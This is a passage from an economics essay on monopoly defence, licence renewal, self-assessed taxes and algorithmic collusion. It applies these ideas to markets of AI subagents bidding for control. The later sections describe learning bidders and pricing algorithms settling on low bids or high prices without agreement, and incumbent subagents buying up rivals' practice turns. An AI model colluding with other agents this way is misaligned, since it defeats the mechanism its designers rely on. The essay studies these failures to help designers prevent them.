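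In their reply, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) agreed with the Chicago school that a firm cannot normally profit from contracts like these. Exclusion is profitable only under limited conditions, one of which is that a seller must reach a large scale to survive. Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier tested the theory in a laboratory study, also called *Naked Exclusion*. Letting the buyers talk to one another made exclusive contracts less powerful, even though nothing they said was binding. This supports the view that the problem is partly one of coordination.

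Search fits the theory's condition about scale well, because an engine needs many queries to become good, but it fits the rest of the theory less well. Apple alone was large enough to make a great difference to a rival, and it knew this, since it repeatedly asked for more freedom. The $20 billion explains Apple's willingness to sign better than a failure to coordinate with Samsung does.

### What the court changed

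The remedy had to address a feedback loop in which Google used the profits from one round of contracts to pay for the next and gained more query data each time. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) barred Google from making exclusive contracts for its search engine, browser and AI assistants. Google may no longer require phone makers to install its search engine as a condition of getting its app store, or tie payments to keeping a default for more than a year.

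The judge also ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, and to supply them with search results and advertisements while they develop their own. A competitor can use Google's results for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and the limit falls over five years. AI chatbot companies can qualify if they plan to compete in search. The judgment lasts six years and lets Google keep Chrome, which the government had wanted it to sell.

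Google can still pay to be the default. The judge accepted that distributors would have an incentive to stay with Google "because it can pay more", but feared that banning the payments would do serious and in some cases "crippling" harm to the companies that depend on them. The opinion leaves open the possibility of a later ban if competition doesn't recover.

The one-year limit works like a maximum length for multi-step control contracts, since a rival has to fund only one year at a time. But a short contract doesn't help a rival that loses every annual auction. If a default is worth 10 to Google and 6 to a rival with less data and fewer advertisers, Google wins each year by paying a little over 6. The rival never gets the queries that would make the default worth 10 to it as well. Data sharing could close this gap without a ban on payments if the shared data are enough to make the rival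 competitive.

Both sides appealed. Google asked the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported that the company's October 2026 filing argued that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The government's appeal no longer seeks the sale of Chrome but does seek a ban on search-related payments. It argues that the judge put possible harm to Google's partners ahead of restoring competition. State enforcers also asked for the ban, and Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their warning that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its past gains.

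The appeal was still undecided in early December 2026. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides had jointly asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December. Meanwhile, they were arguing in the lower court over how to carry out the remedy.

### Paying more than a newcomer can

The judge found that Google's payments also discouraged Apple, a possible competitor, from launching a search engine, though Apple had built the capacity to do so. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why an incumbent will often outbid a newcomer for whatever the newcomer needs to enter the market.

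Suppose an incumbent monopolist earns 10, but if a newcomer entered, each would earn 3. Someone is selling a patent that would let the newcomer enter. The newcomer will pay up to 3 for it. The incumbent will pay up to 7, because that is what it would lose if the newcomer got the patent. The incumbent therefore gets the patent for slightly more than 3, even if it has no use for the invention.

The incumbent has more at stake because competition reduces the firms' combined profit. In this example, two competitors earn 6 between them, while a monopolist earns 10. If the newcomer's product instead appealed to different customers and each firm could earn 6, the newcomer would pay up to 6 and the incumbent only up to 4. Pre-emption therefore works best against newcomers that closely resemble the incumbent.

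Buying such patents also becomes expensive if there are many ways to enter the market. With 7 to protect, the incumbent can afford two at a little over 3 each, but not a third. If it becomes known for buying, people will have a reason to create things for it to buy.

Jennifer Reinganum (1983) made a different objection in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*. Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent knows exactly what it is buying, whereas firms in a research race don't know who will succeed or when. The incumbent is still earning money from its old product, so part of what it gains from a discovery only replaces profit it already had.

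Suppose the old product earns 6 and a much better one would earn 10 and make the old one worthless. Each laboratory has a 20% chance of finding the better product, and if two succeed, each is equally likely to get the patent. If only the newcomer has a laboratory, the incumbent expects to earn 4.8. Building its own would raise this to 5.64, a gain of 0.84. The newcomer expects to earn 1.8 from its laboratory even if the incumbent builds one too. If a laboratory costs 1.5, the newcomer will build one and the incumbent won't.

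The two results apply at different times. Early in a race, when most projects will fail, the incumbent has less reason to invest than the newcomer. Once a rival's project begins to look promising, there is less uncertainty, and the incumbent can offer to buy it. The incumbent may therefore succeed in buying a replacement that it was unlikely to invent itself.

### Drug firms that bought competing projects

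In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for purchases of this kind in the drug industry. They thought some firms were buying projects to end them.

Suppose a new drug would cost 5 to finish developing and would earn 10, of which 7 would come out of the profits of an incumbent's existing drug. An independent owner would finish it and make 5. The incumbent would not, because launching the drug would raise its total earnings by only 3, less than the cost of finishing it. But the incumbent can protect the 7 by buying the project and shelving it. Any purchase price between 5 and 7 leaves both the seller and the incumbent better off, while patients go without the new drug.

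Drug development is a good setting for studying this question because companies report each stage of testing, whoever owns the project. The researchers followed about 16,000 projects. They counted an acquisition as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease by the same biological mechanism. They compared how often development continued before and after overlapping acquisitions with how often it continued before and after other acquisitions.

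Projects that went to an overlapping buyer were 23.4% less likely to continue than those that went to a non-overlapping buyer. The researchers estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or roughly 46 to 63 a year.

The drop in development was larger when the buyer faced few competing drugs and when its own patent had a long time to run, which is when ending a rival project is most valuable. A firm with a similar drug could also simply be better at recognising a project that would have failed anyway, as most drug projects do. But that skill should be equally useful however many competitors the buyer has and however long its patent lasts. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the size at which firms had to notify the antitrust authorities, which better judgement about drugs would not explain.

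The possibility that some closures save money is harder to dismiss. A firm with two nearly identical projects may sensibly stop paying for one, even though patients might have gained from price competition between the two. The estimates don't show how often the savings outweigh that loss. They also leave out projects that exist only because their founders hoped to sell to a large company. If the law stopped every such sale, investors might fund fewer new drugs.

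The estimates also imply that more than nine in ten acquisitions were not killer acquisitions, and they come from an industry where overlap is unusually easy to measure. They are good evidence that firms sometimes buy rivals to shut them down, but they don't reliably indicate how often this happens in other industries.

In the best-known recent case about buying rivals, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, accused Meta of protecting a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Meta kept both services running. The FTC's evidence included a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because the FTC had not shown that it still had a monopoly. He counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors because people now use them, like Facebook and Instagram,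 largely to watch videos from strangers.

The ruling did not depend on whether Meta had bought the two companies to avoid competing with them. If Meta did buy them for that reason, the plan may have worked for years before TikTok arrived, or Instagram might never have become a serious rival without Meta's money. Nobody can observe what an independent Instagram would have done. The FTC has appealed, and Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reported that business groups had urged the court not to revive the case.

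### Denying a rival its trials

Most of these practices have no direct counterpart in an internal market. The subagent that sells control usually has to take the highest bid, so an incumbent cannot sign up customers in advance. Except for the mergers in Ngo's model, subagents buy control rather than one another, so they cannot buy a rival and shut it down. But an incumbent can buy the turns that a newcomer needs to learn the job or show how well it can do it, much as Google's contracts took the queries that would have improved other search engines.

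Suppose control is worth 6 a turn to the incumbent and 4 to its best rival. In a first-price auction, the incumbent wins by bidding just over 4 and keeps almost 2. Control is worth only 3 to a newcomer at first, but would be worth 6 after ten turns of practice. From then on both would bid 6 and neither would make a profit. The newcomer would gain nothing from practicing, while the incumbent would lose almost 2 on every later turn, or almost 100 over the next 50. As in Gilbert and Newbery's auction, the incumbent has more reason to buy the practice turns than the newcomer does.

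A newcomer that would learn to earn 9 has more to gain, because it could make 3 a turn while the incumbent would lose only 2. But while it practices, it earns only 3 a turn and has to outbid an incumbent that can offer 6, so it loses at least 3 a turn, or 30 over the ten practice turns. With a starting balance of 10, it can afford only two of those turns.

An incumbent that bids up to 6 here does nothing wrong by the test of deterrence, because control is worth that much to it. The newcomer fails because nobody will finance its training. If the incumbent bids 7, it loses 1 on the turn, which makes sense only as a way to keep the newcomer from learning. Google and the US government disagree about much the same distinction.

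An incumbent's uncertainty about which newcomers will succeed protects some of them. Suppose that keeping a newcomer out means paying 7 a turn instead of 4 for ten turns, which costs an extra 30. This is worthwhile only if the newcomer would have had more than a 30% chance of learning to earn 6. If most newcomers were hopeless, the incumbent would do better to let them try. It would have more reason to act against one that had already won a few turns and was improving.

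A designer can protect other subagents by giving them trials directly, either by leaving subagents out of some auctions at random, as Chang and colleagues did, or by guaranteeing each newcomer a turn, as *Economy of Minds* does. One turn may be enough to test a subagent with fixed skills, but a subagent that improves with practice would need a longer run of guaranteed turns.

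## Licences that must be re-won or taxed

American Airlines and Google had held their positions for years before a court examined how they defended them. A government that grants an exclusive licence, such as the right to run a city's cable television or use a band of radio frequencies, can decide in advance how someone else may take it over. The designer of an internal market can do the same. But a holder who expects to lose a licence soon has little reason to invest in the assets that come with it.

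### Competition for the right to serve

Some services are cheapest when one company provides them, because a second set of pipes or cables would only duplicate the first. In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz argued that such a company need not charge a monopoly price. A city could let companies compete for the franchise, the exclusive right to serve, and award it to whoever promised the lowest price. If cable television costs $5 a month per household to provide and several companies want the franchise, their bids should fall to about $5, even though only one company will lay cables.

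*Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) describes the reply from the economists Oliver Williamson and Victor Goldberg. Cables last for decades and are worth little anywhere else, so a company will lay them only under a long contract. But nobody can write a contract that covers every change in costs and technology over fifteen years. The city will have to renegotiate, and by then it faces one company instead of several bidders.

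*Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (Williamson, 1976) supported this argument with the case of Oakland, California. In 1970 Oakland offered a 15-year cable franchise to the company that bid the lowest monthly fee for basic service, and left the price of extra channels to be agreed later. This invited misleading bids. Suppose one company would charge $4 for the basic service and $4 for the extras, while another promises $2 for the basic service and plans to ask $8 for the extras. The second company wins, and households that want both pay $10 instead of $8.

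After the award, the city and the company argued over prices, quality and the pace of construction. The contract let the city end the franchise if the company fell behind schedule, but the city was unable or unwilling to take over the system and pass it to another operator, so it could only regulate the company or accept a monopoly.

Williamson wrote long before the contract was due to expire, but he expected similar trouble at renewal. Suppose a cable network is worth 50 in place and 5 as scrap. If the incumbent has to hand the network over for 5, it will stop making repairs as the contract nears its end. If it can demand 50, and perhaps exaggerate what it spent, a newcomer will see little to gain from bidding.

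Incumbents nearly always kept their franchises. The economist Mark Zupan counted 3,516 renewal decisions in the 1980s, and the city replaced the operator in only seven. The law was partly responsible. Neeman and Orosel (2004) note in *Contestable Licensing* that, under a federal act of 1984, a city could refuse renewal only if the company had broken its agreement and had been given a chance to put things right. The *Cable Franchise Renewal Fact Sheet*, written for a city's residents, describes the formal process as a kind of litigation, designed in part to protect the incumbent.

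Seven replacements in 3,516 decisions could also mean that most operators were doing a good job. Zupan compared 59 renewed franchises with 66 new ones and found significant differences in only two of six terms, the number of channels and the price of the main premium service. If incumbents had been exploiting their security, they would probably have won better terms on more of the six. Prager (1990) surveyed officials in 221 communities and found that operators broke some promises, but not severely, and that concern for their reputation seemed to restrain them. More than a fifth of the communities still reported problems such as serious disputes, late construction or poor service. Crocker and Masten add that these studies could not establish whether regulation would have worked better, because nearly all cable systems operated under franchises.

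### Letting rivals challenge at any time

Neeman and Orosel propose a licence that any rival can challenge in any period. The rival bids a lump sum, the incumbent may answer with its own bid, and the higher bidder pays the regulator and holds the licence until the next challenge. The regulator uses its own judgement only if the bids are equal. It then keeps an incumbent that has provided good service and replaces one that has not, without having to prove poor service in court.

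Suppose good service earns the operator 4 a year, poor service earns it 6, and the interest rate is 10%. Providing good service and keeping the licence for ever is worth 40, while providing poor service for one year and then being replaced is worth about 5.5. An equally capable rival would also bid up to 40, so the regulator's judgement decides the contest. Bidding costs money, so a rival that knows it would lose to a good operator doesn't bid. The good operator can therefore invest without much fear of losing the licence.

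This scheme depends on leaving the operator an economic rent. If good service earned only 0.3 a year, the licence would be worth 3, and the operator would do better to take 6 and leave. The operator must also look ahead. A subagent trained to maximise its immediate reward would take the 6 over the 4, so this rule is a poor fit for a market of myopic subagents. Even with far-sighted companies, Neeman and Orosel found other equilibria in which service stays poor, and they could rule these out only by assuming that companies use simple strategies.

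### Radio licences and newcomers who stay away

Governments often auction radio frequencies to mobile phone companies, and these auctions can fail because newcomers don't bid. Paul Klemperer, an economist who helped design Britain's 2000 auction, explained why in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002). Suppose a licence is worth 10 to an incumbent and 8 to a newcomer, and preparing a bid costs 0.5. In an ascending auction, where bidders openly raise their offers, the incumbent can answer every bid up to 10. The newcomer would waste its 0.5, so it doesn't bid, and the incumbent pays the minimum price. If each company instead submits one sealed bid and the winner pays what it bid, the incumbent will want to offer well under 10. It might offer 7, and then a newcomer could win with 7.5.

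Uncertainty about the licence's value further discourages newcomers from bidding, because a newcomer that outbids an incumbent with good knowledge of the market has probably paid too much. Klemperer's example is the 1995 sale of mobile licences in Los Angeles, where the local telephone company advertised its determination to win. The licence sold for $26 per resident. In Chicago, a less attractive market where the main local company could not bid, the price was $31.

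Britain had four mobile networks and at first expected to sell only four new licences. Klemperer and his colleagues planned an ascending auction that would stop when five bidders were left, followed by sealed bids for the four licences. The sealed round would have given a newcomer some chance of beating an incumbent. When a fifth licence became available, the government reserved the largest one for a newcomer and used an ordinary ascending auction for all five. Nine newcomers took part, and the sale raised £22.5 billion.

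The reserved licence sold for about £4.4 billion, while Vodafone, an incumbent, paid about £6 billion for a slightly smaller one. Such a discount for newcomers is one cost of a set-aside, though here the set-aside may have created a good deal of competition for the other licences. A few months later, the Dutch government held an ascending auction of five licences in a market with five incumbents. The strongest potential newcomers joined forces with incumbents. Versatel, the only remaining newcomer, left the auction after an incumbent threatened to sue it for bidding merely to push up prices. The sale raised less than €3 billion, under a third of what the British result had led the government to expect.

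Denmark's 2001 sale also offered as many licences as there were incumbents, but it used sealed bids. A newcomer won one of the four licences, and one incumbent got none. Revenues from the three sales are hard to compare because telecoms shares fell sharply between the first and the last. The Danish newcomer is better evidence for Klemperer's point, because it entered even though it seemed to have no chance of winning.

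A regulator can also cap how much spectrum one company may hold. This addresses the problem Gilbert and Newbery identified, in which an incumbent buys something it does not need so that a rival cannot use it. In Britain's 2018 auction the regulator, Ofcom, limited each company to 37% of all mobile spectrum. A second limit, on the frequencies that phones could already use, kept the largest holder from bidding for one of the two bands on offer. But the same cap applies to a company that wants to hoard spectrum and to one that has the most customers to serve.

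Neither kind of rule guarantees that the newcomer will last. In 1996 the United States reserved licences for small companies and let them pay in instalments. The largest winner, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion, went bankrupt before building a network, and kept the licences out of use for years while it fought the government in court. The company that took over Britain's reserved licence built a network, now called Three, but merged it with Vodafone's in 2025.

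Even when licences expire, regulators tend to leave them with their current holders. In March 2025 Germany's Federal Network Agency extended the three established mobile companies' expiring frequency licences by five years without an auction. In return, the companies had to expand fast coverage to nearly the whole country. The agency also told them to negotiate over sharing low frequencies with 1&1, a newcomer that had none of its own. Low frequencies travel further and penetrate buildings better, so a network without them is expensive to build. The decision favours investment over letting licences change hands, and it leaves 1&1 dependent on its rivals' cooperation.

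### Naming a price and paying tax on it

A self-assessed tax is meant to produce some turnover without a fixed expiry date. The holder of a licence names a price, pays a percentage of that price as tax, and must sell to anyone who offers it. The economist Arnold Harberger suggested the method in 1965 to make property owners report honest values. In *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (2017), the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed using it much more widely to keep owners from holding out for high prices.

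To see how the tax changes the price, suppose a licence is worth 0.5 to its holder, and one possible buyer may value it at anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If the holder names a price p, the chance of a sale is 1 − p. With a tax rate of τ, the holder expects

p × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p − τ × p

The first term is the income from a sale, the second is the value of keeping the licence if no sale occurs, and the third is the tax. The price that makes this sum largest is

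p = (1.5 − τ) / 2

Without a tax, the holder names a price of 0.75, so a buyer who values the licence at 0.6 goes without it, even though it is worth more to that buyer than to the holder. At a tax rate of 0.5, the holder names a price of exactly 0.5, and every buyer who values the licence more can buy it.

*Ownership of the Means of Production* (Weyl and Zhang, 2016) explains the result by treating the licence holder as both a seller and a buyer at the price it names. The holder sells the licence to a buyer with some probability, and through the tax it buys back a fraction from the government. It wants a high price if the chance of a sale exceeds the tax rate, because it is then mostly a seller, and a low price if the tax rate is higher, because it is then mostly a buyer. When the two are equal, it has no reason to misstate its value. In the example, the chance of a sale at a price of 0.5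 is one half, the same as the tax rate.

A tax rate that is right for an average holder is too high for those who value the licence most. At a tax rate of 0.5, the same calculation gives a price of 0.65 for a holder that values the licence at 0.8. A buyer who values it at 0.7 could then take it from a holder that would have made better use of it.

### What the tax does to investment

An improvement that makes the licence worth 1 more to everybody also raises the named price by 1. The holder gains that 1 whether it sells or not, but pays τ more in tax, so it keeps 1 − τ. Weyl and Zhang show that the holder therefore stops investing once the next unit of improvement would cost more than 1 − τ, although investing is efficient until the cost reaches 1.

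Suppose an improvement worth x costs 2x² to make. Adding this to the example gives:

| Tax rate | Price, leaving out the improvement | Improvement made | Total value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.719 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.19 | 0.734 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.719 |

A tax rate of 0.5 moves the licence to the holder who values it most, but the loss from neglected investment cancels the gain. Half that rate achieves three-quarters of the gain and loses much less investment. Low rates generally do more good than harm, because the first sales a tax brings about are the most valuable, while the first improvements it discourages were barely worth making. Weyl and Zhang conclude that, in their model, some tax is always better than none.

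They suggest setting the rate at about half the rate at which similar assets already change hands. In a simulation loosely based on existing markets, this rate was 2.5% a year and raised the value of the assets by about 4%. Both figures depend on how much owners would invest and how widely buyers differ in what they would pay.

Weyl and Zhang (2022), in *Depreciating Licenses*, turned the idea into a licence for public resources. Each year a fixed share of the licence, say a tenth, reverts to the government. The holder names a price for the whole licence, then either buys back the tenth or sells the other nine-tenths at that rate. This has the same effect as a 10% tax.

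The American debate over radio licences shows why some economists wanted something between a short term and a long one. Licences there traditionally run for 10 or 15 years to encourage investment, but Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang note that such long terms make it hard to move spectrum to better uses. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues the licences, tried three-year terms for one band, companies complained that they could not recover the cost of some equipment in that time. In 2018 the FCC replaced those terms with renewable ten-year ones. But in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang also point to renewable television licences, which delayed valuable changes for years. The FCC eventually had to pay broadcasters about $10 billion to give up frequencies that mobile companies wanted.

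Under a fixed ten-year term, a holder gets ten years' benefit from equipment it installs at the start but only one year's benefit from equipment it installs in the last year. A depreciating licence has no last year, so although the holder gives up some of the value of every improvement, its incentive to invest stays the same throughout.

### Evidence from Taiwan and the laboratory

Taiwan used self-assessment for land from 1954 to 1977. Only the government could force a sale, and it rarely did. In *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation* (2012), Yun-chien Chang found that most landowners declared less than the market value, mainly because the tax rate was much higher than the chance of a forced purchase. This is what the theory predicts. A self-assessed tax therefore needs active buyers, because owners can avoid tax by declaring a low value when nobody is likely to buy at that price.

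*Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) tested such a tax in a laboratory, with students playing landowners. A developer needed four neighbouring plots, so any one owner could block the project by holding out. In the control group, another student played the developer and made offers over up to five rounds, each extra round costing the developer money. In the taxed group, the four owners each declared a price after chatting by text, and a computer bought all the plots if the prices totalled less than the plots were worth to the developer.

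In the taxed group, 94.2% of owners still declared more than their land was worth to them. But they usually overstated by little enough that the project remained profitable. When the project was worthwhile, the developer got all four plots 83.3% of the time in the taxed group and 50% in the control group. The taxed group captured 92.3% of the possible gains, compared with 41.1% in the control group.

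Besides the tax, the taxed group differed in having no bargaining, no delay and a computer that could not become impatient. DeSantis and colleagues attributed nearly half of the difference in gains to the cost of delay. Their later study, *Laboratory Experiments of Land Assembly Without Eminent Domain* (2022), used a better control, in which owners also declared prices but their declarations did not affect their taxes. Two versions of the tax still produced more sales and larger gains, but the effects were either statistically insignificant or temporary. Much of the improvement in the first experiment therefore probably came from replacing haggling with declared prices. This is encouraging for a market of subagents, which could use declared prices without any tax, but it is weak support for the tax.

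The owners in the experiment could also collude. The correct tax rate depended on the chance of a sale, which fell when the neighbours declared higher prices. If all four owners declared prices high enough to rule out a sale, none of them would owe any tax. Only one of the thirty groups worked this out. Capable subagents might find it more easily, but a fixed tax rate would remove this particular opportunity.

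### Objections to forced sale

Many people dislike the idea of losing a home or business to any stranger who pays the price. They can protect themselves by naming a high price, but the tax then falls hardest on those who are most attached to what they own and may have little cash. This objection matters less for subagents, which have no homes, than a related one about assets that are worth more together. Suppose a company holds ten neighbouring licences that are worth 10 together but almost nothing with a gap in the middle. If it names a price of 1 for each, a raider can buy one for 1 and demand much more to give it back. If it names 9 for each to prevent this, it pays tax on 90 for a bundle worth 10. The usual remedy is to let the holder name one price for the whole bundle, but then a newcomer who needs only one licence must pay for all ten.

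A price fixed for a year also brings back the hyena problem, so the holder has to revise it whenever there is news. Although forced sales stop a rich holder from refusing to sell to a poor challenger, they also let a rich challenger buy out a poor holder. An incumbent could use them to buy out each newcomer, at the newcomer's honest price, before it became a serious competitor. The tax would make this more expensive only if the incumbent had to keep paying it on the licences it bought.

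### What an internal market could copy

An internal market already holds frequent auctions for control, so the most useful lessons concern multi-step contracts and the treatment of newcomers. Handing over equipment, which Oakland could not manage, can be easier in software. The designer could require each subagent to keep its working notes in a common store and pass them to the next subagent that wins control. A milder version of the handover problem would remain, because a subagent that gets nothing for its notes has little reason to write good ones.

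A set-aside would reserve some turns for subagents that have won few auctions. For example, the designer might bar the incumbent from one task in twenty, chosen from those where mistakes do little harm. The designer would have to forbid newcomers from selling their reserved turns, or a rich incumbent would buy them. NextWave's bankruptcy illustrates the risk of lending newcomers money to bid with, since the loan encourages them to promise more than they can earn. The designer can avoid this by setting the price of reserved turns.

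A cap could limit any subagent to, say, 40% of turns, but it would have to count copies and near-copies together to work. Otherwise, in a market like the Hayek machine, where parents share in their offspring's profits, a family of subagents could hold nearly every turn while each member stayed under the limit. Duplicates also keep prices close to what a turn is worth in Chang and colleagues' auctions, so a designer would have to let copies bid against each other while limiting how many turns the whole family can win.

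The self-assessed tax is best suited to contracts that last many steps. A displaced incumbent receives the price it named, whereas in the earlier auctions it received nothing. Suppose the rest of a contract is worth 100 to the incumbent and 130 to a newcomer. An incumbent that names 125 gains 25 from being replaced, so it has good reason not to interfere with its rival. To stay, it would have to name more than 130, and at a tax rate of 2% per step, the 30 above its own value would add 0.6 to its tax at every step. Unlike the deep market's holding charge, this tax rises with the price the incumbent names.

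The tax rate would also influence how far ahead subagents plan. With a depreciating contract that loses a tenth at every step, a subagent keeps only about 35% of a gain that arrives ten steps later, and about 12% after twenty. A designer could shorten the horizon by raising the rate, without relying on free riders. The tax would discourage a useful plan as much as a harmful one with the same timing. It would also take money out of the market, and a designer could return the money as equal allowances so that newcomers gain on balance.

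The tax also affects which improvements benefit a subagent most. In the example with no tax, a subagent that tidies its notes for everyone keeps the whole gain, because buyers will pay for it. If it develops a private shorthand, it keeps three-quarters of the gain on average, because it is replaced a quarter of the time and then gets no benefit. At a tax rate of 0.5, it keeps half the gain from either. At 0.7, it keeps 30% of the gain from the open notes and 40% of the gain from the shorthand, so a high tax would steer subagents towards work that nobody else can use.

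## When learning bidders stop competing

An internal market works only if its subagents bid against one another, and subagents that learn from experience may stop doing so. Suppose two fetchers both bid 2.4 for a delivery robot that stands in front of an open door. Each wins half the time, and the winner collects a parcel worth 10, for a profit of 7.6. Economists call keeping bids low in this way collusion, or tacit collusion if the bidders never agree to it.

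Low bids do extra damage in an internal market because bids are paid to the subagent that held control before. If the fetchers bid too little to cover the cost of opening the door, no subagent will open it. Collusion among the fetchers would therefore make the whole system short-sighted, even when the long plan is useful.

### How bidders can collude without messages

Patient bidders can keep bids low by punishing any bidder that raises them. Suppose control is worth 10 to each of two subagents, and both bid 2 and win half the time, for an average of 4 per auction. Either could bid 2.1 and make 7.9 in one auction. But if its rival then bids 10 in the next three, it makes nothing in those and ends up with 7.9 over four auctions, instead of the 16 it would have averaged by still bidding 2. A myopic subagent would bid 2.1 anyway, because it considers only the current auction.

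Bidders with no memory of past auctions cannot punish rivals, but they can still settle on low bids. If two bidders happen to try a low bid at about the same time, both get a good result and tend to return to that bid. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza analysed such correlated errors mathematically and called the effect "spontaneous coupling".

Learners may also stop experimenting before they discover a better bid. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which prices then stay high, for any number of sellers. Making subagents myopic should prevent punishment schemes, but it does not prevent this failure to learn.

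### Whether pricing algorithms learned to punish

The best-known evidence of punishment comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Its simulated sellers set prices repeatedly and could see the prices from the previous round. They used Q-learning, which estimates each action's Q-value, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another.

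The sellers settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one seller cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The sellers were not programmed to collude. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose, but it was still substantial with three or four.

The sellers needed hundreds of thousands of rounds for their pricing to stabilize. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that prices in the German petrol market change about once an hour. At that rate, a million rounds would take about 114 years. Subagents could complete a million auctions much sooner, so slow learning would not protect an internal market from collusion for long.

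Critics have questioned whether the sellers learned a strategy. Calvano and colleagues had raised the same doubt about an earlier study, in which sellers kept prices high even when they were myopic and had no memory. Such sellers cannot sustain a punishment scheme, so they had probably just failed to learn the best response.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, raised the same doubt about Calvano and colleagues' sellers. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same environment, then switched off learning and tested them. On average, prices had settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When they forced one seller to cut its price, its rival responded by cutting its own in 1,013 pairs. But when they forced one seller to raise its price, which helps the rival, the rival still cut its own in 960 pairs.

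This result does not settle the question, because a punishment rule could in principle respond to any change. Stronger evidence is that a seller could have profited by cheating. Undercutting for a single round lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best possible response to the partner's fixed policy would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. Prices stayed high because the sellers had never found that response, not because punishment had made it unprofitable.

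When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers that had trained with different partners, four-fifths of the price increase disappeared. Calvano and colleagues had tried this while letting the sellers keep learning, and prices partly recovered after tens of thousands more rounds. This collusion seems to be mostly a habit specific to each pair. An internal market could disrupt it by changing who bids against whom, much as context swapping stopped Krueger and colleagues' learners from cooperating with their past selves. It would have to do so often enough to keep new habits from forming.

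### Low bids in first-price auctions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) tested even simpler learners. Two Q-learners bid for an item worth 1 to both, choosing among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Their only memory of past auctions was an estimate of each bid's value. After a million auctions, the average winning price was 0.95 in second-price auctions but only 0.24 in first-price auctions.

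The difference came from what happens after one bidder tries a higher bid. Suppose both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction, so each wins half the time and makes 0.35 on average. One then tries 0.35, wins every time and makes 0.65. The other starts losing and tries new bids until it also settles on 0.35. Each now makes only 0.325 on average, less than it recorded at 0.30, so both tend to drift back down.

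In a second-price auction, a bidder that outbids a rival at 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.80. It has no reason to stay just above its rival, so bids climb and stay high. When Banchio and Skrzypacz started both bidders at 0.40, competition returned in the second-price auction but not in the first-price one. Low bids also persisted in first-price auctions when the bidders never stopped experimenting.

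Designers of internal markets may face the same problem. Gemp and colleagues chose first-price auctions so that sellers would earn enough, but sellers could earn too little in that format too if the bidders learn as these did.

Competition returned when the auctioneer told bidders the lowest bid that would have won. A bidder could then work out what every possible bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. After both bidders had moved to 0.35, they could calculate that 0.30 would lose, so they stopped returning to it, and bids rose to about 0.90. Google began giving bidders this information when it moved its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format in 2019.

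The information works by making the learners more short-sighted. They judge a bid of 0.30 by how it would do today, not by what they earned when both bid 0.30. Banchio and Skrzypacz warned that the same information could help bidders with longer memories collude, because they could see when a rival had raised its bid.

Adding a third bidder made collusion harder at a discount factor of 0.99, but collusion returned at 0.999. Adding an outsider that bid at random between 0 and 1 pushed most of the two learners' bids up to 0.60 or 0.65, although they would have earned the most together by bidding 0.50. An internal market could supply its own random bidder, as Trivedi and colleagues suggested for other reasons.

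### How much the format matters

Rawat (2026) found in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* that the number of bidders affected prices much more than the auction format did. The study ran 1,024 simulations that varied ten features of the auction and the learners, most of them the kind of choice earlier studies had fixed in advance. Q-learners with a value of 1 paid an average of 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions. Going from two bidders to four raised the price by about 0.17. Bidders with a discount factor of 0.95 paid about 0.09 less than those with a factor of 0, so myopic bidders competed harder in these auctions.

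An earlier version of the study, titled *Algorithmic Collusion in Auctions*, reported that first-price auctions lowered revenue by 0.09. The loss was 0.14 when learners experimented by picking bids completely at random, but only 0.03 when they favoured bids that had done fairly well. The conflicting results suggest that the format's effect depends heavily on how bidders experiment. Rawat's learners began by bidding at random and slowly did so less often, whereas random bids never made up more than 2.5% of bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's main experiment.

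Rawat's results also suggest that feedback is a less reliable remedy. Showing bidders the previous winning bid raised revenue by about 0.04. But averaged over both formats, learners that updated their estimates for all bids at once paid about 0.07 less than learners that updated only the estimate for the bid they had used.

Other kinds of bidder changed the ranking of the formats. Second-price auctions raised more money from contextual bandits, which predict a bid's payoff from the circumstances of each auction. First-price auctions raised more from bidders that spread a fixed budget over many auctions. Subagents that cannot bid more than their wealth resemble these budgeted bidders in some ways, though they can earn their money back. A designer would therefore have to test the format with the bidders the market will use.

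### A weak bidder that wins by exaggerating

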